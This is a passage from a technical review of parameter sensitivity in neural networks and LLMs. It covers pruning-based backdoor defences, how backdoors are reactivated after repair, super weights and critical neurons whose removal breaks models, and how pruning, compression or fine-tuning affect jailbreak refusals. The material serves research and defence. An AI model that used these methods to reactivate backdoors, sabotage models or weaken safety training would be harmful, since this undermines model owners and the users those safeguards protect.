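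Generative models show a similar trade-off. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) tested fine-pruning on a model that generates molecules. Removing 20% of the neurons left the backdoor with a 67% success rate. Removing 30% lowered that rate to 54% but also reduced the share of valid molecules to 86%. In *Watch the Watcher!* (2024), ANP reduced a backdoor's success rate in an image diffusion model to below 20% only when clean accuracy fell below 25%.

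Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) tested 16 defences against eight backdoors in 122,236 experiments, reported in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*. Most of the newer defences were not much better overall than two early ones. Dunnett and colleagues also pointed out that most filters respond to the trigger at least a little, so filters do not divide neatly into clean and backdoored ones. Any cut-off therefore tends to leave part of the backdoor in place or remove something useful.

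Many published defences have not been tested rigorously. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. In their own experiments on the full ImageNet, only one defence, applied before training, removed backdoors without ruining clean accuracy. They did not test fine-pruning, ANP or channel Lipschitz pruning.

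### Backdoors that return after further training

A low attack success rate after pruning doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained repaired networks for five more epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger and the attacker's label. The attack's average success rate on networks repaired with ANP rose back to about 82%. Networks that never had a backdoor did not learn one from the same training, so the repaired networks must have kept some trace of the original backdoor.

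Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors without changing the weights. They trained a small program to add a perturbation of up to 16/255 to each image. On triggered images, this raised the attack's average success rate against five repair methods by 66 percentage points. The same perturbations had little effect on images without the trigger or on networks that had never been backdoored, so they were not just adversarial perturbations of the ordinary kind.

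A repair can last longer if the defender knows the trigger. When Min and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored ResNet-18 on triggered images with correct labels, the attack's success rate was 1.34%, and it rose only to 2.22% after the attacker trained the network further. Defenders rarely have such images, so they also developed a method that uses reconstructed triggers and pushes the weights further from those of the backdoored network. With this method, the success rate after further training was 4.55%.

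Backdoors can also return after pruning in models that combine images and text. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B regained high success rates after fine-pruning or channel Lipschitz pruning when the attacker trained the model on as few as 50 altered examples. Removing the weight directions that the backdoors used, instead of whole neurons, made the backdoors return much more slowly.

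## Fragile parameters in large language models

Research on weight sensitivity in large language models has mostly found weights that the model needs for almost everything it does. Setting a single weight to zero leaves some models unable to write a sentence. Practical methods for language models therefore try to protect the most sensitive weights, whereas adversarial neuron pruning deletes the most sensitive neurons of an image classifier to remove a backdoor. Pruning removes a backdoor cleanly when the neurons behind it do little else.

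A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts real text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward part expands the list of numbers that represents the token, then shrinks it again with a matrix called the down projection. A skip connection adds the result to the signal that runs through all the layers.

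### Super weights

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-7B depends on one of its seven billion weights, located in the down projection of an early layer. They called it a super weight. The accuracy in the table is an average over seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Change to Llama-7B | Accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
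| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Super weight removed | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 largest other weights removed | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed, its main effect restored | 50.09% | 721 |

Most of the seven tests are multiple choice, so an average of 35% is close to guessing. On the test where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.51% to 0.52%. Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, so size alone does not explain its importance.

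Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for activation spikes. Each output of the down projection is a weighted sum of its inputs. If the inputs are 100, 1 and 1 and the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, the output is 199.5, and nearly all of it comes from the first input multiplied by its weight. They run one prompt through the model and look for a layer where the down projection has an extreme value in both its input and its output. The position of the input spike gives the weight's column, and the position of the output spike gives its row. They then set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the spikes have mostly gone. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, but Phi-3-mini had six.

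Skip connections carry the output spike to all later layers, where its size and position are the same whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight shrinks the spike by 75%. Restoring the spike by hand recovered a little over 40% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways. Without it, the model gives much more probability to common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

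A signal that is the same for every prompt carries no information about the prompt, and works more like a fixed setting that the later layers have learned to depend on. This may be why removing it does so much damage. It also suggests that someone who attacks the model through its prompts would have little influence over the signal.

Two years later, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed the published super weights from five models, which raised perplexity at least several hundredfold in each. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Multiple-choice tests can miss the damage because a model that can no longer produce coherent text may still pick the right answer from four options.

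They then removed the two largest weights from each of five other models, saw no effect, and concluded that super weights are not universal. This doesn't follow, because they chose the weights by size instead of looking for activation spikes, and Yu and colleagues had already shown that removing thousands of large weights can be harmless. A weight's size relative to its neighbours may be more useful than its size alone. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) searches for columns whose largest weight is at least 1,000 times the median, and this rule recovers the published positions in three Llama models without running a prompt.

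Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks called experts, may depend less on single weights. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), a small test for the company Ceramic, found activation spikes in every mixture-of-experts model it tested but true super weights only in Qwen3-MoE. These were in three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified as critical. Wesel suggests that training usually spreads the work over many experts, which keeps any one weight from becoming indispensable, but did not test this by training models in different ways.

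### Neurons that fail together

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for critical neurons instead of single weights, in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Their method has two stages:

1. Add strong random noise to the numerical form of a short text, 100 times over, and measure how much each neuron's output changes on average.
2. Set the neurons' outputs to zero one after another, starting with the one that changed most and keeping the earlier ones at zero, until perplexity has risen at least tenfold.

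The first stage resembles the neuron sensitivity that Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured in image classifiers, but it uses random noise instead of an attack. Weaker noise gave unstable results, so the noise has to be large, and the ranking therefore does not describe the response to slight changes in the input. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for five of the models.

| Model | Neurons removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
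|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 13.36 | 379,000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The rise in perplexity of 20 orders of magnitude occurred in Gemma-7B, although the abstract connects it with a 72-billion-weight model. A model that guessed evenly among all tokens would have a perplexity of a few hundred thousand at most, so the highest values mean that the model confidently predicts the wrong tokens. Qwen2.5-32B was much harder to break. Three models with 70 or 72 billion weights scored exactly zero on seven tests after losing their critical neurons. Guessing would earn some points on the tests that are multiple choice, so the models had probably stopped giving readable answers.

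The neurons were critical only as a group. Llama-3.2-1B has four of them and a normal perplexity of 17.9. Removing any one raised perplexity to at most 18.5, and removing any three raised it to at most 24.9, but removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. A test that removes neurons one at a time, like the kernel test for image classifiers, would have shown almost no damage.

Most of the critical neurons are outputs of down projections, where super weights also produce their spikes, so the two studies may partly describe the same thing. Qin and colleagues argue that their neurons are not just extreme values, because the results were the same in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. That rules out rounding errors but not extreme values, since a huge activation stays huge at any precision. Their better evidence is a comparison on three of the largest models, where removing up to 1,000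 neurons with the largest activations raised perplexity only modestly.

### Multiplying weights by gradients

A large weight may have little effect on the loss, and a weight with a steep gradient may be so small that removing it changes nothing. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, therefore multiply the two:

WAG = −θ × ∂L/∂θ

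Here θ is the weight and ∂L/∂θ is the gradient of the loss with respect to it. Changing the weight from θ to θ(1 + ε), for a small ε, changes the loss by about −ε × WAG, so the score measures sensitivity to percentage changes. Rescaling the layers without changing the model's outputs changes the raw gradient but not the score.

For the three-weight classifier (2, −1, 0.5) on the input (1, 1, 1), the gradient is about −0.18 for every weight, which gives scores of 0.36, −0.18 and 0.09. Removing a weight means setting ε to −1, so the score also roughly predicts how much the loss will rise. On this input, it correctly predicts that removing the second weight lowers the loss and that removing either of the others raises it.

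Datta and colleagues tested models with 3, 4 and 12 billion weights on programming, mathematics and common-sense questions. When they set about 1,500 weights with extreme scores (one in two million) to zero in Llama-3.2-3B, its performance fell almost to zero on most of the tests. Removing the same number of weights chosen by value alone or gradient alone did much less damage. On one arithmetic problem, Qwen3-4B repeated the name "Greg" endlessly after losing 8,000 weights with extreme scores, but it still solved the problem after losing 8,000 chosen by value alone or gradient alone.

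Removing the weights with the lowest scores also made the models collapse, although by the formula this should lower the loss. Datta and colleagues use the formula to help explain the collapse, but it holds only for small changes. Removal changes a weight by 100%, and the experiment removes thousands at once. Most of the selected weights were in the last layers, whereas super weights are usually in early ones, so the two methods seem to find different weak points.

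### One measure for weights and inputs

These methods all look for parts that a model cannot lose. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Breach in the Shield*, apply a single measure to both the weights and the input, which could be a pixel or one of the numbers that represent a token. They call it first-order local influence, or FI:

FI = maximum over all small changes of (change in f)² / (distance moved)²

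Here f is −log P, where P is the probability of the answer the model chose. The distance is how far the whole set of answer probabilities moves, so FI compares the effect on the chosen answer with the effect on all the answers. The maximum has an exact solution:

FI = gᵀ G⁻¹ g, where G = sum over answers y of P(y) × s(y) × s(y)ᵀ

The vector g is the gradient of f with respect to the numbers being changed, and s(y) is the gradient of log P(y). When G has no inverse, Dai and colleagues use a singular value decomposition to leave out the directions that have no effect. For a single weight, the formula becomes

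FI = s(chosen)² / sum over y of P(y) × s(y)²

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Increasing one weight changes their log probabilities at rates of −1, 1 and 1, so its FI is 1/(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 1. Another weight only moves probability from C to B, with rates of 0, 1 and −1, and its FI is 0. A third weight has a hundredth of the first weight's effect, with rates of −0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, but its FI is also 1.

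Rescaling the weights does not change FI, which avoids the problem with measures of flatness. Dai and colleagues count this as an advantage, but the third weight shows its drawback. For a single weight and a single input, FI also ignores how strongly the weight affects the output. When there are only two possible answers, every weight that has any effect gets the same FI, (1 − P)/P. The formula alone therefore gives little reason to expect that removing high-FI weights does the most damage, so the case for using FI depends on experiments.

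In the input experiments, Dai and colleagues ranked pixels, or the numbers representing tokens, by FI. They then either blanked out the top ten pixels or made harmful shifts to the top 0.1% of the numbers. The table compares FI with random selection and with the most damaging of the other measures they tried.

| Model and change | Original accuracy | Random choice | Best other measure | FI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
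| Qwen-VL, ten pixels | 81.4% | 81.2% | 66.8% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ten pixels | 89.0% | 89.1% | 77.8% | 76.8% |
| Pythia-1B, token numbers | 29.0% | 28.8% | 24.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, token numbers | 82.3% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

The image rows are for recognising actions, and the text rows are averages over four school and professional subjects. In Qwen-VL, the pixels FI found were much more damaging than those the other measures found, but in the other models the simpler measures did almost as well. In one example from an earlier version of the paper, by Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), Qwen-VL had to find the decomposer in a picture of an ocean food web. Blanking out the top ten positions lowered the probability of the correct answer, "bat star", from 0.72 to 0.43, so the model chose "kelp". An attacker who can only type text could not make the changes to the token numbers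 directly.

Dai and colleagues also removed weights from models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions, removing the 2% to 3% of weights with the highest FI lowered accuracy by up to 75%, while removing a random 5% often had almost no effect. The difference was smaller when the models wrote longer answers. Removing 6% of the weights from Llama 3 8B reduced the overlap with its original answers (1 means identical text) to 0.46 for high-FI weights and 0.52 for random ones. Removing 10% reduced the overlap to 0.09 and 0.25, respectively. Even 1% of an eight-billion-weight model is 80 million weights, so this weakness is spread across far more weights than the weakness associated with super weights.

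The measure is the same for weights and inputs, but the experiments test them separately. They do not show that harmful input changes act through the high-FI weights, or that protecting those weights reduces the harm.

Dai and colleagues used the measure to protect weights when merging a mathematics model with a medical one. Merging combines the weights of two models that started from the same base, to get the skills of both without more training. If a weight was among the highest in FI in only one of the two models, the merged model kept that model's value. They tried three merging methods: averaging the weights, adding both models' changes to the base (task arithmetic), and TIES, which drops the smallest changes and then keeps the larger of any that conflict. The table gives the average accuracy on mathematics and health questions.

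| Merging method | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| Task arithmetic | 58.7% | 58.6% |
| TIES | 58.1% | 59.5% |

The TIES figure is for protecting weights in the step that drops small changes. Protecting them in the later step gave 58.4%. The original models scored 61.6% on mathematics and 72.4% on health, so even the best merged model lost nearly 12 points on health. Protecting too many weights also lowered accuracy. The comparison doesn't include a merged model that protects the same number of randomly chosen weights, so part of the small gain may come from changing fewer weights.

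### Keeping critical weights through compression

The rounding step in quantisation is proportional to the largest weight, so setting that weight aside makes the step finer for all the others. Storing the three-weight classifier's weight of 2 separately halves the 4-bit step from 2/7 to 1/7. Yu and colleagues used this idea to compress language models by setting the super weight aside, clipping the other extreme weights, rounding everything and then putting the super weight back at full precision. This made simple rounding work with much larger blocks.

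*Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* reports that when one method compressed Llama-2-7B, a single column with a super weight accounted for 0.020 of the 0.067 rise in loss. Storing up to four such columns at 16 bits, as the paper does, adds only 0.00003 bits per weight on average. *Float8@2bits* (2026) exempts whole down projections that contain super weights from its strongest compression, but only in some Llama and Qwen3 models.

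Datta and colleagues used their score to choose 5% or 10% of the weights to keep at 16 bits, and stored the rest at 4 bits. Llama-3.2-3B then solved 35.2% of programming problems on average, compared with 29.7% when they chose the weights by size. An older method that also uses the curvature of the loss reached 34.8%, a difference from their score's result that is within the variation between runs.

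### Fine-tuning selected weights

The experiments on super weights, critical neurons and compression all use ordinary text. Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *I-GUARD*, instead select weights by their part in mistakes on altered text. The alterations imitate social media, with words spelled as they sound or with numbers in place of letters. The method works as follows:

1. Find training texts that the model classifies correctly until somebody alters the spelling.
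2. Temporarily set a random share of the weights to zero, compute the gradient of the loss, and record the absolute value of gradient times weight for each weight.
3. Repeat this many times on the original and the altered texts, and add up the scores for each.
4. Subtract each weight's score on the original texts from its score on the altered ones, and select the weights with the largest differences.
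5. Freeze the other weights and train the selected ones on both kinds of text.

The repeated random removal approximates the Shapley value, a concept from game theory that divides a result fairly among the players who produced it. The calculation uses the same product as Datta and colleagues, but without the sign. Scoring Llama's billions of weights would take too much computation, so I-Guard uses LoRA, a technique that trains only small add-on matrices, and scores only those matrices.

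Mamta and Cocarascu tested I-Guard on fact checking in English and on judging the sentiment of mixed Hindi and English posts. They report that it made Llama and BERT, an older and smaller language model, more robust to altered spelling, and that it balanced robustness with accuracy on the original texts better than other defences did. It also helped against deleted, inserted and repeated letters. Unlike Pravin and colleagues' selective backpropagation, which trains image classifiers only on clean data, I-Guard trains on attacked inputs, so some of the benefit would probably remain with a different choice of weights. Training an equal number of randomly chosen weights on the same texts would test this.

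Subramanian and colleagues ran a similar control for ordinary fine-tuning. When they trained only the 4,096 weights of OLMo-1B they had selected as super weights, accuracy on the science questions fell from 60.65% to 26.30%, close to guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the down projections instead raised accuracy to 64.18%, although they ran that control only once. Yu and colleagues had found just two super weights in this model, so most of the 4,096 selected weights were probably ordinary large weights. Still, the result shows that training only the weights that look important can be a poor choice.

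### Pruning and refusals of harmful requests

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to give an answer its safety training taught it to refuse. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) tested whether pruning makes jailbreaks less effective. They used WANDA, a method that scores each weight by its absolute value times the length of the vector of signals that enter it. If these lengths are 1, 1 and 10 for the three-weight classifier, the scores are 2, 1 and 5. WANDA then removes the weight −1 first, whereas pruning by size would remove 0.5 first.

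Researchers removed 10%, 20% or 30% of the attention weights from three models with seven billion weights each, without retraining. They then tested the models on 225 harmful tasks combined with ten jailbreak prompts. Moderate pruning raised the refusal rate of Llama-2 Chat by an average of 8.5% over five categories of harm and also helped Vicuna, but made little difference to Mistral. With 30% of its attention weights removed, Llama-2 Chat refused less often than before pruning.

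Llama-2 Chat had the most safety training of the three and refused most often before pruning. Pruning therefore seems to strengthen refusals a model has already learned, and it did not create them in Mistral. Hasan and colleagues attribute the gain to sharper attention, which makes the pruned model attend less to the story surrounding a harmful request.

Further tests on Llama-2 gave weaker results. One test used requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, in the same jailbreak prompts. Another used GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a request. The last column gives accuracy on school mathematics problems.

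| Attention weights removed | Refusals of 5,720 AdvBench prompts | GCG successes out of 10 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,699 | 4 | 19.71% |
| 10% | 5,704 | 5 | 17.82% |
| 20% | 5,706 | 4 | 18.20% |
| 30% | 5,695 | 0 | 15.47% |
| 40% | – | 4 | – |

The best pruned model refused only seven more AdvBench prompts than the original. Hasan and colleagues call the GCG result at 30% pruning statistically significant (p = 0.03). But Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples, gives about 0.09 for none out of ten against four out of ten, and they compared four levels of pruning. The attack succeeded as often at 40% pruning as without pruning. Resistance to hand-written jailbreaks got worse only at the 30% level.

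Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that the effects of safety training depend on a small share of a model's weights. Compression could therefore weaken refusals while leaving scores on ordinary tests almost unchanged, especially if harmless text is used to choose which weights to remove. Tests of a compressed model need to measure its responses to harmful requests as well as its perplexity and general knowledge.

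Fine-tuning can damage the same weights. Qi (2026) reports in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* that shielding safety-critical weights during 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on new tasks kept the loss of safety within 1%. In models without safety training, updating 1% of the weights for 100 steps more than halved the success rate of attacks.
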